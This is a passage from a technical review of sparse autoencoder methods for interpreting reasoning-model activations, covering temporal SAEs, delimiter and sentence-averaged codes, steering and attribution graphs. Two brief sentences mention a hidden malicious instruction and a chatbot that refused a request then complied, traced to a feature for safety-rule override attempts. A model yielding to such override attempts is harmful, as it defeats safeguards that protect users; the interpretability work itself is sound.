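The contrastive term does not depend on where a step begins. Of the 22 pairs of adjacent tokens in the pen solution, 21 lie within a step, and one crosses the boundary between the full stop of step 1 and the word "After". Training rewards similar codes for that pair as much as for the others, even though a feature that marks the start of a new step would have to change there.

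Training also favours features that distinguish one text from another, such as "about pens". A feature for "this step is correct" would be active in most steps of most solutions, so it would make codes from different texts more alike and could raise the loss. A count of the tokens since the last delimiter has a similar problem, because it takes the same values in every text. It changes gradually within a step, which the contrastive term permits, but resets to zero at each boundary. A step's opening word is present at only one token, so it suits the low-level group better.

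A Temporal SAE can still represent these properties. Its low-level features can do so, and its high-level features may too if that helps reconstruction. But the new term gives little reason to expect an improvement over an ordinary SAE.

Even conceptual features may not be smooth. Der and colleagues point out that in token-level SAEs they often activate at scattered positions in a text. For example, a feature for checking might activate strongly at "Check" and at the equals sign, but weakly in between.

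Bhalla and colleagues also tried pairing each token with a random one fewer than 25 tokens earlier, instead of with its neighbour. In Pythia, this made five-feature probes 11 points better at predicting which question a token came from and 10 points worse at predicting its part of speech. For short steps like Ana's, many of these pairs would span two steps, so this would probably make the features better at identifying the problem and worse at separating its steps.

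They come closest to testing length in an analysis of human preferences between pairs of chatbot replies. Rejected replies averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38. Some features, such as one for "transition words and phrases", were more active in the rejected replies, and the difference in their activity correlated with the difference in length. This helped uncover a bias in the dataset. But those features seem to track the style of longer replies, and a feature for transition words wouldn't show whether a step has ten tokens or thirteen.

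### Do SAEs treat positions as independent?

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, give a more general criticism of ordinary SAEs. They read the SAE loss as a problem in Bayesian statistics. Minimising it amounts to finding the most probable codes for the observed activations, given a prior, which is an assumption about how likely different codes are before any data. For an SAE with sparsity penalty R, the prior over the codes of T tokens is

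P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

The prior is a product with one factor per token, so the codes are independent under it. If "about pens" is active at "has", that doesn't make it more likely to be active at "60". The factor is also the same at every position, so the number of active features has the same prior distribution at the start of a text as after 500 tokens.

Lubana and colleagues show that real activations behave differently. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations at a given position grew steadily as the text went on. A weighted sum of the activations at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. (In a model with 2,304 dimensions, like Gemma-2-2B, 500 random directions would account for about 22%.)

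An independent prior doesn't force the SAE's codes to be independent, though, because the activations at "has" and "60" can both contain a strong signal for pens. The prior matters more when signals are weak or few features can be active, because the SAE can't use evidence from neighbouring tokens to decide which features to keep.

Luo and colleagues found signs of such a loss. After a feature of an ordinary SAE was active, later activations stayed more aligned than usual with the feature's direction. This alignment lasted longer in real documents than in documents assembled from unrelated sentences. Adding a weighted copy of an earlier token's code to the current token's reconstruction also reduced the error, but only when the earlier code came from the same document.

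### Separating the old from the new

Lubana and colleagues' alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, gives each token two codes that share a dictionary D:

x̂ₜ = D(pₜ + nₜ)

An attention layer computes the predictable code p from earlier activations. The novel code n is an ordinary sparse code for what remains after subtracting Dp. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty on n alone, so p can have any number of active features.

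Suppose a dictionary has two directions at right angles, "about pens" and "subtraction". Every token before the minus sign in step 2 has strengths (2, 0), and the minus sign has (2, 3). If the attention layer averages the earlier tokens, the predictable code at the minus sign is (2, 0) and the novel code is (0, 3). An ordinary SAE limited to one active feature per token would drop "about pens" at the minus sign because "subtraction" is stronger.

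The attention layer uses the current activation to set the weight of each earlier token, so the "predictable" code is not a forecast made before the token appears. At "After", the code can depend on the word "After" itself, and a probe on it would therefore not test whether the model had predicted how the step would begin.

On stories, web text and source code, the method reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations about as accurately as ordinary SAEs. This comparison favors the method, because its predictable code has no limit on active features and, according to Luo and colleagues, its attention layer adds about a billion parameters. They found that the method reconstructed activations less accurately than their own did under an equivalent budget.

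The predictable codes reflected which stretches of text belong together. In 50 short stories with clear event boundaries, written by GPT-5, tokens' predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events. Ordinary SAE codes and the novel codes showed little similarity even within an event.

Lubana and colleagues also tested sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. The predictable codes related the parts of these sentences in nearly the same way as in unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat", while ordinary SAE codes differed sharply between the two.

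The researchers obtained some causal evidence from lists of words produced by random walks on a small graph. Given enough of such a list, a model starts to predict words that are neighbours in the graph. The researchers replaced the final token's representation with that of another word. This changed the predictions as the graph implied for four of nine words when they used predictable codes, and for none when they used the other codes.

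The story result is the most relevant to reasoning, because a step resembles a small event. But the stories had obvious changes of scene, whereas both steps of the pen solution are about Ana's pens. The two steps' predictable codes might therefore be nearly the same.

### New to the token or new to the step?

Yang and colleagues also want to separate new information from old, and they do it for a whole step by giving SSAE's decoder the earlier text. The two methods would divide step 2 differently:

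| Part of step 2 | Temporal Feature Analysis | SSAE |
|---|---|---|
| "60", repeated from step 1 | Partly predictable from earlier activations | Little to store |
| "42" | Novel, unless the model has already computed it at "=" | Little to store if the decoder can subtract |
| "32", if the model makes a mistake | Novel | Costly to store |

Temporal Feature Analysis can remove only what a combination of earlier activations supplies, not what a decoder could calculate. Correct and incorrect results might therefore be equally new under this method, so it has no equivalent of the extra information that SSAE may need to encode an error, which could help SSAE's code reflect errors.

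The methods also differ in what they count as the past. By the final full stop of step 2, the subtraction has already appeared, so information about it may be in the predictable code. No single novel code would then contain everything the step added. Researchers could pool the novel codes of the step's thirteen tokens, or change the attention layer to use only tokens from before the step.

Temporal Feature Analysis keeps the old information in a separate code instead of discarding it, so a probe for logical fit could use both codes.

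### Letting each feature have its own timescale

Luo and colleagues object that both methods fix in advance which part of the code should change slowly. Their Persistent SAE learns a number λ between 0 and 1 for each feature and uses it to update a running state:

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

Here a is the feature's ordinary activation at the current token, and the decoder reconstructs the model's activation from the states h. A feature with λ near 0 follows the current token, while one with λ near 1 changes slowly.

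Such a state could in principle carry information about a step's first word to the end of the step. If a feature for "After" had λ = 0.95 and were active only at that word, 54% of its state would remain at the final full stop, twelve tokens later. With λ = 0.5, only 0.02% would remain. Luo and colleagues found that fast features tend to respond to words and parts of words, so a feature for "After" would probably lose most of its state before the step ended.

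Slow features were more often active at punctuation and conjunctions, so delimiters are a sensible place to look for them. The slowest features identified the current subject in a series of exam questions almost as well as features chosen using subject labels. They also kept a trace of a malicious instruction hidden in a document for longer than ordinary SAE features did, in a test that extended 350 tokens past the end of the document. A state that lasts this long would mix many short steps together, because nothing resets it at a delimiter.

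### Tests on reasoning text

Bhalla et al., Lubana et al. and Luo et al. don't test the length, first token or correctness of reasoning steps. No other 2026 work seems to have tested these properties with these methods, though two 2026 studies do apply Temporal SAEs to mathematical reasoning.

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) uses Temporal SAEs as a baseline for a new method that compresses all the activations so far into 128 numbers. The comparison used 100 solutions by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. One language model described the course of the reasoning from the text, and another described it from the codes alone. A panel of models then rated how similar the two descriptions were, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 3.52 for an ordinary SAE, 4.86 for a Temporal SAE and 5.74 for the new method.

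This suggests that temporal training helps show what a model is broadly doing, such as setting up a problem or checking a result. But the codes summarised windows of 50 tokens, and the whole pen solution is only 23 tokens long, so the scores are weak evidence about single steps. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu grouped the high-level codes into phases token by token, the phases switched often and at seemingly arbitrary places.

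*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a Temporal SAE to guide the training of a small mathematical model. It averages selected features over each sentence and gives tokens more or less weight in training, depending on how far these averages move from a reference model's. Accuracy averaged 38.40% on five benchmarks, compared with 36.67% for ordinary training. About three quarters of that gain comes from AIME 2024, where the difference is two problems out of 30. The study also chose its features with ReasonScore, so they may track cue words.

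Bhalla and colleagues suggest extending their method to several levels, such as paragraphs and sentences. For reasoning, the contrastive term could pair tokens from the same step and compare them with tokens from other steps of the same solution. An "about pens" feature would not help much with this comparison because it is active in every step, so the high-level features would have to represent something that distinguishes step 2 from step 1. Training would require information about where each step begins and ends, which a Temporal SAE currently doesn't use.

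## One vector per step: the delimiter token or the sentence average

A Temporal SAE still gives each token its own code, so step 2 of the pen problem has thirteen codes to combine. Researchers can instead choose one vector per step and train an ordinary SAE on only those vectors. The vector can be the activation at the delimiter that ends the step or the average of the step's activations, and the two contain quite different information.

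### Training only on delimiters

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, use the delimiter in a method they call RISE:

1. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, solves 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.
2. The researchers split each solution into steps at its line breaks.
3. They run the model over each question and solution again, and save the activation at every delimiter in one chosen layer.
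4. They train an SAE with 2,048 features on the saved activations.

The model's activations have 1,536 dimensions, so the dictionary has only about 1.3 features per dimension. Zhang and colleagues chose a small dictionary because they expect reasoning behaviours to be much less complex than language as a whole.

RISE calls its saved vectors "step-level activations", but each one comes from a single token, and the SAE reconstructs it in the usual way. RISE is therefore a token-level SAE trained on selected tokens. Any information its features reveal about a step must already have been in one token's activation, so its successes are evidence against the view that token activations lack information about steps.

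Selecting only delimiter tokens may still make that information easier to find. An ordinary SAE uses many of its active features to identify the current token. At delimiters that token is nearly always the same, so the decoder's offset can supply that part of the activation. The features can then represent what differs between delimiters, such as what the last step did and how the next one will begin.

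The choice of delimiter comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, a method for steering reasoning models. They write that the activation at a double line break contains all the information in the step and determines the first token of the next step. The claim about the next token follows from how the model works. The claim that the activation contains all the step's information is an assumption, although it fits the evidence that models gather information at punctuation.

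So a delimiter can encode both the step before it and a prediction of the step after it. Suppose a model writes step 2 and then "Wait, did she give the pens away first?" The delimiter after step 2 may encode a prediction that the model is about to reflect, while the delimiter after the "Wait" step may encode that it has just done so. RISE assigns each delimiter to the step before it, as does *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) when it applies SEAL. Labelling each delimiter with the functions of both the step before it and the step after it would show which step a feature tracks.

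### Labels and clusters

To interpret the features, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 label each step as reflection (checking earlier reasoning), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other. The prompt contained only the step, so GPT-5 had to identify reflection without the earlier reasoning.

On more than 85% of steps, the labels agreed with those of two other language models and with a simple search for 17 phrases such as "wait" and "another approach". Zhang and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the labels are reliable. It also means a keyword search could have produced most of the labels, so features that match them may be tracking cue words.

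The researchers then found the most active features for each label and plotted their decoder directions in two dimensions, using a method that puts similar directions close together. The reflection and backtracking features formed compact groups that partly overlapped. Features for other steps were more scattered, which makes sense for a category that includes everything else.

They repeated this for every layer and measured the separation with silhouette scores, which compare distances within a group with distances to other groups. Separation was generally better in later layers, with a slight dip shortly before the last. They rescaled the scores across layers, so the results show which layers separate the groups best but not how well any layer separates them.

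### Steering at the delimiter

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the features affect what the model writes. They averaged the directions of features specific to reflection into one direction w and scaled the activation's component along it. Removing the component h has along w gives

h′ = h − w(w · h)

while adding w(w · h) doubles it. They did this at the end of every step as the model solved problems from AIME 2025. The average number of reflection steps changed steadily with the strength of the intervention:

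| Component along the reflection direction | Reflection steps |
|---|---|
| Reversed, at half its size | 58.6 |
| Removed | 73.6 |
| Unchanged | 90.5 |
| Doubled | 131.0 |
| Multiplied by 2.5 | 166.9 |

(The formula for variable strength has the opposite sign in the paper, but the worked example there supports this reading.)

Removing the same direction also reduced the number of reflection steps outside mathematics, from 53.2 to 45.4 on GPQA Diamond and from 35.6 to 26.0 on a set of logic puzzles. Removing a backtracking direction similarly reduced backtracking.

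These experiments changed the final layer, which limits what they can show. After that layer, the activation at a delimiter is used only to compute the probabilities of the next token, and later tokens can't attend to it. The intervention can therefore directly change only the first token of the next step, and it affects later text only through that token. If it makes "Wait" less likely, the model will write fewer steps that begin with "Wait", and probably fewer checks.

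This is good causal evidence that features at one token can influence what the next step does. But it doesn't show that features at the delimiter represent the step that just finished, and lowering the probability of "Wait" directly might have much the same effect.

Chen and colleagues ran that kind of comparison for SEAL. They used keywords to sort steps into execution, reflection and transition (a change of approach). Their steering vector was the average delimiter activation for execution steps minus the average for the other two kinds. They added it at layer 20 of 28 in the two smaller models, so later layers could process the change and later tokens could attend to it. As a baseline, they penalised words such as "wait" and "alternatively" during generation. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

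| Model | No change | Penalty on cue words | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.0% (4,526) | 76.6% (3,340) | 78.0% (3,154) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.8% (3,389) | 87.4% (2,807) | 89.4% (2,661) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 90.4% (2,113) | 89.4% (1,966) | 91.0% (1,716) |

For the smallest model, the penalty alone gave 9.6 of the 11 points that SEAL gained. SEAL did better in all three models, but by only seven to ten problems out of 500. It may have done better partly because the penalty applies to single tokens, and the models replaced some of the penalised words with other expressions of doubt. So the steering vector seems to do more than suppress a few words, though much of its benefit may come from suppressing them.

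### Confidence about how to begin

Zhang and colleagues also looked for features related to confidence, which is hard to define with a list of words. They gave each of the 2,048 features a score, added the features' directions to the activation in proportion to these scores, and adjusted the scores to minimise the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible tokens. They called the directions with the highest scores confidence vectors.

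This experiment also used the last layer at delimiters, so the entropy is that of the next step's first token. If the probabilities of "After", "She" and "Then" are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03 nats. Changing them to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 lowers it to 0.39. The lower entropy means less uncertainty about how the step begins, but not necessarily about how many pens Ana has left.

Steering with these features on AIME 2025 reduced the average number of reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and the average number of backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. The most common openings changed from words such as "Wait" to numbers and other tokens typical of calculation. Accuracy fell from 23.33% to 20.00%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

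In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues learned a separate combination of the top three confidence vectors for each problem at test time, which raised accuracy by up to 4.66 points and shortened the output by 13.69%. They present confidence as a behaviour discovered without human supervision. The SAE learns its dictionary without labels, but the researchers chose entropy as the target, just as they used GPT-5's labels to select the reflection features.

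### Long responses, not long steps

RISE's result about length concerns whole responses. Zhang and colleagues compared the most active features at delimiters in responses under 1,000 tokens with those in responses over 8,000 tokens. In middle and late layers, the two sets of features formed distinct clusters.

This test gives every step of a response the same label, so both steps of the pen solution would count as "short", although one has ten tokens and the other thirteen. Position could also produce the clusters, since a delimiter 5,000 tokens into a response can only come from a long response. Reflection could produce them too, if longer responses contain more of it. Comparing delimiters that appear at similar positions and follow steps with similar functions would remove much of this ambiguity.

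### A theorem about recovering the model's directions

Zhang and colleagues support RISE with a theorem. They assume that each delimiter activation has the form

h = Wa + ε

where the columns of W are the model's true behaviour directions, a is a code with at most k active entries, and ε is a small amount of noise. They also assume that:

- no two directions have a cosine similarity above μ, which is less than 1;
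- k is less than c/μ, for some constant c;
- every active entry has a strength of at least α;
- the SAE uses ReLU.

According to the theorem, if the SAE has unlimited training data, any local optimum of its training objective recovers W, apart from the order and scale of W's columns.

The first assumption is a strong hypothesis about how models represent reasoning, and the proof also needs an upper limit on feature strengths, which the stated conditions don't include. It bounds the overlap between features as though every active feature had the minimum strength α. Suppose α is 1, μ is 0.1, and two features are active with strengths of 20 and 1. An inactive direction with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the stronger feature then has a product of about 2, which could easily exceed that of the weaker active feature. The proof puts the upper bound at 0.2, apart from noise.

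The limit on k is strict as well. If 2,048 directions pointed at random in 1,536 dimensions, the most similar pair would have a cosine similarity of about 0.13, and the proof would allow at most four active features. Clusters of similar directions lower the limit further, to one active feature if the maximum similarity is 0.5. So the clustering that Zhang and colleagues present as evidence for meaningful features may make their theorem less applicable.

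The RISE paper checks the theorem's conditions on the learned dictionary, because nobody can observe the true one. The theorem is supposed to show that the two dictionaries match, so this check is partly circular. The proof also doesn't rule out poor local optima. In practice, SAEs trained from different starting points often learn different features, which we would not expect from the theorem. The interventions are much better evidence for RISE than the theorem is.

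### Averaging a sentence and sorting it into categories

Venhoff and colleagues split text into sentences at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, and averaged the activations within each sentence. They collected 430,122 sentences from reasoning models' answers to 12,102 exam questions on many subjects. They trained TopK SAEs on the sentence averages, with dictionaries of 5 to 50 features, allowing three active features per sentence.

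A dictionary this small works as a clustering method. If only one feature could be active, the SAE would describe each sentence with a single direction and a strength. Training would place, say, 15 directions so that each suits a large group of sentences. With three active features, a sentence can also belong to one of the 455 possible sets of three categories from those 15, and its strongest feature serves as its main label.

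Such a code can't represent most of a sentence's details. The correct step "60 − 18 = 42" and the incorrect "60 − 18 = 32" would probably both be coded as arithmetic, with similar strengths. The method can show what kind of step a sentence is, but there's little reason to expect it to show whether the step is correct.

To name a category, the researchers gave a language model 100 sentences that activated the feature most strongly and 100 random ones from the same group. It wrote a title and a description. They then scored each set of categories on three criteria:

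- **Consistency:** how accurately a language model can use the descriptions to decide whether a sentence belongs to a category.
- **Completeness:** how well sentences fit the categories they were assigned to, in a language model's judgement.
- **Independence:** the share of pairs of categories that a language model considers sufficiently different.

The researchers used the average of the three scores to choose the layer and dictionary size, and settled on 10 to 20 categories for most models. Human judgements agreed only moderately with the models' scores, with coefficients of 0.45 to 0.52, although agreement was much higher for clearly defined categories. A person also independently named one model's 15 categories. Of the 14 matches with the language model's names, only eight were exact. In the other six, the person tended to describe the subject of the sentences, while the language model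 described their function.

Some categories seem to follow subject or format. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B, a small model trained by reinforcement learning, one of the ten categories is "Legal Findings and Conclusions". None is for backtracking or checking. Perhaps this model rarely does either, or ten categories are too few to include uncommon functions.

The categories appear more stable than the features of large SAEs, but the test used to measure this may be too easy to pass. Venhoff and colleagues trained one 15-feature SAE five times from different starting points, and on average 93.3% of features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7. They also report that directions within a single SAE usually had similarities near 1.0. If that was true of these five SAEs, many wrong pairings would also score above 0.7. Comparing the matched pairs with all the other possible pairs would show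 whether the categories are stable.

### Using the categories to steer a base model

To find out whether the categories correspond to something a model can do, Venhoff and colleagues used them to steer base models, which have had no special training in reasoning. For each base model, they had a "thinking" model that someone had trained from it. The current version of the experiment works as follows:

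1. The thinking model solves a problem. The base model reads the solution and predicts each next token.
2. Wherever the base model's most probable token differs from the one in the solution, the SAE encodes the thinking model's activation at that token. The strongest feature gives the category.
3. The researchers train one steering vector per category, and a small network that sets its strength, to make the base model predict the thinking model's token.
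4. The base model solves new problems while a classifier chooses when to apply each vector.

The main measure is how much of the accuracy gap between a base model and its thinking model steering closes. If the base model solves 50% of problems and the thinking model solves 75%, closing 76% of the gap means solving 69%.

Venhoff and colleagues report that, across nine pairs of models, steering closed about 76% of the gap for thinking models trained purely by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for those trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation adds new ones. The first version, from October 2025, reported up to 91% for one pair and concluded that thinking models in general mainly learn when to use existing abilities.

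The test provides less evidence about the categories than these figures suggest. In an ablation from the first version, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.4% on MATH-500 without steering and 84.4% with it. Choosing the category at random for each token still gave 77.8%, so only about a third of the improvement depended on choosing the right category. That version also used a general vector for the style of thinking models, which gave 76.8% alone.

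Small interventions can also have large effects when well timed. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* reports that about 8% of tokens account for most of the gap between a small base model and a stronger reasoning model. Venhoff and colleagues steer between about 5% and 29% of tokens, depending on the models and the test. So knowing where to intervene may matter more than describing each sentence well.

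Venhoff and colleagues also train the SAE on sentence averages but apply it to the activation at a single token, where the current word has much more influence. This may explain a strange result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. On MATH-500, 82% of the steered tokens belonged to "Problem Restatement" and 17% to "Metacognitive Markers". It is hard to believe that so many of the sentences involved served to restate the problem. A fairer test of sentence-level features would have to encode a sentence's average activation once the model finished it, then use the result to steer the next sentence.

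### What each vector keeps

For step 2 of the pen problem, the two choices would preserve different things:

| Information | Activation at the delimiter | Average over the step |
|---|---|---|
| Opening word, "After" | Present if attention has brought it forward | Present, but mixed with twelve other tokens |
| Length | Present if the model keeps track of it | Mostly lost |
| Wrong result, "32" | Possibly strong, if the model has computed that it is wrong | Weaker if only one or two tokens contain the signal |
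| Function | May be mixed with a forecast of the next step | Clearer if many tokens contain weak evidence of it |
| Opening of the next step | Strong in late layers | Mostly lost |

Averaging therefore suits properties that are spread over a sentence, and researchers can extend it to passages and conversation turns. The delimiter seems more promising for errors and forecasts. But the two projects use different models, layers, dictionary sizes and ways of dividing the text, so their results don't show which vector is better. Comparing them fairly would require training both kinds of SAE on the same steps and running the same probes for length, first token and correctness.

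### When the cut moves

The two methods also respond differently when the step boundaries change. Suppose a researcher splits step 2 at its comma, into "After giving away 18," and "she has 60 − 18 = 42." The delimiter method gains a vector at the comma, but the vector at the final full stop stays the same, because an activation depends only on the text up to that token, which the split doesn't change.

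With averaging, splitting a step replaces its vector with two new ones. If a subtraction feature has strength 3.0 at the minus sign and is inactive elsewhere, its average is 0.23 over the whole step, 0 over the first part and 0.375 over the second. An SAE with a cut-off of 0.3 would miss the subtraction in the whole step but detect it in the second part.

A different weakness of the delimiter method is that one vector may have to represent a paragraph with several functions, such as "Wait, did she give the pens away first? No, so 42 is right." If the only line break comes at the end, RISE takes that vector from a position where the model has already resolved the doubt. Averaging by sentence would give the question its own vector.

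The tokenizer can affect the delimiter method too. Some tokenizers have one token for a full stop followed by two line breaks, and another for the two line breaks alone. If researchers save activations only at the line-break token, they miss every step that ends in a full stop. If they save activations at both, some features may only distinguish the two tokens, and a step that ends in an equation will look different from one that ends in a sentence, even if the two steps have the same function.

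## Features from averages over passages and conversation turns

Researchers can also average activations over texts longer than a sentence. Der and colleagues train SAEs on averages over whole conversation turns, and Wang and colleagues train them on averages over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. These SAEs have room for features as specific as a type of mistake, because their dictionaries have tens of thousands of features, compared with at most 50 in Venhoff and colleagues'.

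### Training on the average of a turn

Der and colleagues train an SAE on activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a large public collection of chatbot conversations. The SAE reconstructs x̄, the average activation over a turn, instead of the individual activations. It is otherwise an ordinary BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features, of which 128 are active on average. A token-level SAE of the same size would use an average of 128 features for each token, but this one uses that many for a whole turn, which is about 168 tokens long on average in their data.

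They explain the method in terms of signal processing. If we plot one entry of the activation against token position, a topic such as pens appears as a steady level and individual words appear as rapid ups and downs. Averaging is a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and removes fast ones. A signal of 2 at every token has an average of 2, while one that alternates between 3 and −3 has an average near 0.

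Researchers had used this idea on language models before SAEs became popular. *Language Through a Prism* (2020) filters activations along the token axis to separate information about words from information about sentences and documents. *Spectral Probing* (2022) found that classifying sentiment, topic and entailment depends on signals that change slowly across tokens, which would explain why averages work well for those tasks. Question answering also needs some faster signals. Checking a subtraction may be more like question answering, because the evidence lies in a few tokens.

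### Keeping the tokens as well

An average can't be turned back into separate tokens, so Der and colleagues also tried two designs that represent both. The decoupled design splits each activation into the turn's average and a remainder:

xₜ = x̄ + (xₜ − x̄)

One SAE reconstructs the average, and another, the token-level SAE, reconstructs the remainder at each token. Suppose "about pens" has strength 2 at all 23 tokens of the pen solution, and "subtraction" has strength 3 at the minus sign only. The average contains pens at 2 and subtraction at 0.13. The remainder at the minus sign contains subtraction at 2.87 and nothing about pens, so the token-level SAE doesn't have to use a pen feature at all 23 tokens.

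The drawback is that the two SAEs are causally disconnected. If a researcher removes a turn-level feature by shifting every activation in the turn equally, the remainders don't change, so the token-level features don't either.

The nested design uses a single SAE and reserves half of its features for the average:

loss = Σₜ ‖xₜ − all(xₜ)‖² + α‖x̄ − inner(x̄)‖²

Here all(·) is the reconstruction from all the features, inner(·) is the reconstruction from the reserved half, and α is 1. The reserved features therefore have to reconstruct the average without the other half, but they can also help reconstruct individual tokens.

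The table gives each SAE's squared error as a fraction of the mean squared length of the vectors it reconstructs.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Token-level | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE has an error above 1, which is worse than an SAE that always returns zero. The nested SAE comes close to the best result in both columns, which suggests that one dictionary can cover both scales with little increase in error.

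The columns aren't directly comparable. Averages of different turns probably resemble one another more than single tokens do, so even a constant guess would have a lower error on the averages.

All these turn-level codes are computed from an average that exists only once the turn is complete, so they describe text already written and can't be used to predict it.

### An answer that one dictionary flags as wrong

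One of Der and colleagues' examples directly concerns correctness. A chatbot claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, but the answer is 88. Der and colleagues listed each SAE's 128 strongest features for this turn, adding up the token codes where necessary, and read a language model's descriptions of those features.

The turn-averaged list included features for "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and for confidently stated numerical errors. The nested list also had features for wrong answers. The token-level list had features for digits and numerical reasoning, but none for the mistake.

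The nested result is the most informative because Der and colleagues computed those codes from single-token activations, as they did for the token-level SAE. The features related to errors were therefore active on individual tokens. The nested SAE differed in its training, which rewarded features that describe the whole turn. This supports the argument that the token-level loss favours other features, and it is evidence against the idea that token activations lack the information.

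It is less clear whether the features detect errors. The strongest examples of the digit-puzzle feature are other such puzzles with wrong answers. If chatbots usually get these puzzles wrong, a feature for the puzzle type alone would have the same examples and description. One of the nested features is for number calculations "with frequent errors", which suggests that it is also active on correct ones. Changing 95 to 88 and encoding the turn again would test this, because a feature for mistakes should become much weaker.

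Der and colleagues also chose the example by browsing a pool of 316,000 turns for clear contrasts, so it doesn't show how often the SAEs differ this way. A token-level feature for wrong answers might exist but rank below the 128 strongest.

### Completeness against recognition

For a broader comparison, Der and colleagues had Claude summarise 2,000 turns in 24 fields, such as topic, tone, certainty and factuality. A judge, also a version of Claude, saw a summary and two lists of feature descriptions, then chose the list that covered the summary more completely. The table shows the average win rates. It also shows how often a judge could use a list to pick out its turn from ten candidates, and how similar the descriptions were to the summary according to a separate embedding model, which converts texts into vectors.

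| Features | Win rate for coverage (%) | Turn picked out of ten (%) | Similarity to summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 87.9 | 73.9 | 0.663 |
| Token-level, maximum | 67.0 | 95.0 | 0.617 |
| Token-level, sum | 60.2 | 87.0 | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum | 31.5 | 70.6 | 0.658 |
| Nested, maximum | 3.4 | 57.3 | 0.640 |

Turn-averaged features gave the most complete descriptions, while token-level features were better for identifying a particular text. The details that identify a text can matter a great deal in reasoning steps. For example, the correct and incorrect versions of step 2 have the same topic, tone and style, and differ only in one number.

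The size of the advantage depends heavily on the judge. Across four judge settings, the turn-averaged list's average win rate ranged from 49.1%, about chance, to 83.1%. The lowest rate came from a setting in which the researchers wrote the start of the judge's reply, and they consider that setting unreliable.

The nested results are also hard to explain. About 99% of the features on the summed list came from the half reserved for averages, so that list should resemble the turn-averaged one. The summed list came a close second on similarity but lost most of the judged comparisons. Conclusions about coverage are therefore risky until people have checked some of the judgements.

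### Graphs with one node per turn

Turn-level codes also make it easier to trace how features influence each other. An attribution graph has a node for each active feature and edges that estimate how much one feature's activity changes another's. With a token-level SAE, the number of nodes grows with the length of the text. Across four layers, a conversation with 10 turns and 250 tokens would have about 128,000 candidate nodes with token-level features and about 5,000 with turn-averaged ones.

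Der and colleagues used such a graph to study a 14-turn conversation in which a chatbot refused a request, then complied, then produced repetitive nonsense. They traced the nonsense back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. The graph built from pooled token features led instead to chemical names and the JSON data format.

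The systematic tests support averaging less strongly than this case does. In one test, the researchers wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions and asked eight questions, each related to one paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution rose for every question, but only by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. The increase was nearly the same for all three kinds of SAE.

In another test, they added source features' directions to the activations in 300 conversations and measured the causal effect on the target features. The turn-averaged graphs were smaller, but their edges predicted these effects less accurately than those of the token-level or nested graphs. The nested SAE's features accounted for the largest share of the model's computation, followed by the token-level SAE's.

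In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) build a different kind of graph from averages over whole prompts. They train an SAE with 256 features on GPT-2 Medium's activations on reasoning benchmark questions, then fit linear equations that predict each feature's strength from the others. Switching off a well-connected feature changed its neighbours about 5.7 times as much as switching off a random one.

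But they switch features off in the fitted equations, not in GPT-2, so the result is not causal evidence about the model. Many random features also have no outgoing edges, so switching them off can't have an effect. And despite the title, each code represents a complete question, so the graph can't show the order of reasoning steps.

### Reconstructing a passage or predicting its neighbour

Averaging changes what the SAE receives, but the SAE still has to reproduce any wording that remains in the average. Wang and colleagues therefore vary the target as well. They take two neighbouring passages, A and B, from the same document and run the model on each one separately, so that the activations for A contain nothing from B. If μ_A and μ_B are the average activations and f is the SAE, the losses are:

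- Mean-Chunk: ‖μ_A − f(μ_A)‖²
- Cross-Chunk: ½‖μ_B − f(μ_A)‖² + ½‖μ_A − f(μ_B)‖²
- Joint-Chunk: a weighted sum of the error on the passage itself (0.8) and the error on its neighbour (0.2)

In Joint-Chunk, only half of the features can contribute to predicting the neighbour. The researchers also divide each of its errors by the error of a constant guess, so that the harder task doesn't dominate.

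If A and B describe the same volcano in different words, a feature for volcanoes helps predict B from A, while one for a phrase that occurs only in A doesn't. Learning the phrase therefore helps Cross-Chunk less. A feature for a mistake in A would be useful only if the mistake affected what B was about or how B was written.

Wang and colleagues trained these SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, along with two token-level baselines, a BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE. All five used the same layer, one billion tokens of the Pile, 65,536 features and an average of 128 active features per code. This comparison is therefore much better controlled than the one between SSAE and an unidentified token-level SAE. One remaining difference is that a billion tokens provide a billion training examples for the token-level SAEs but only about five million passage averages.

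### Topics, styles and related passages
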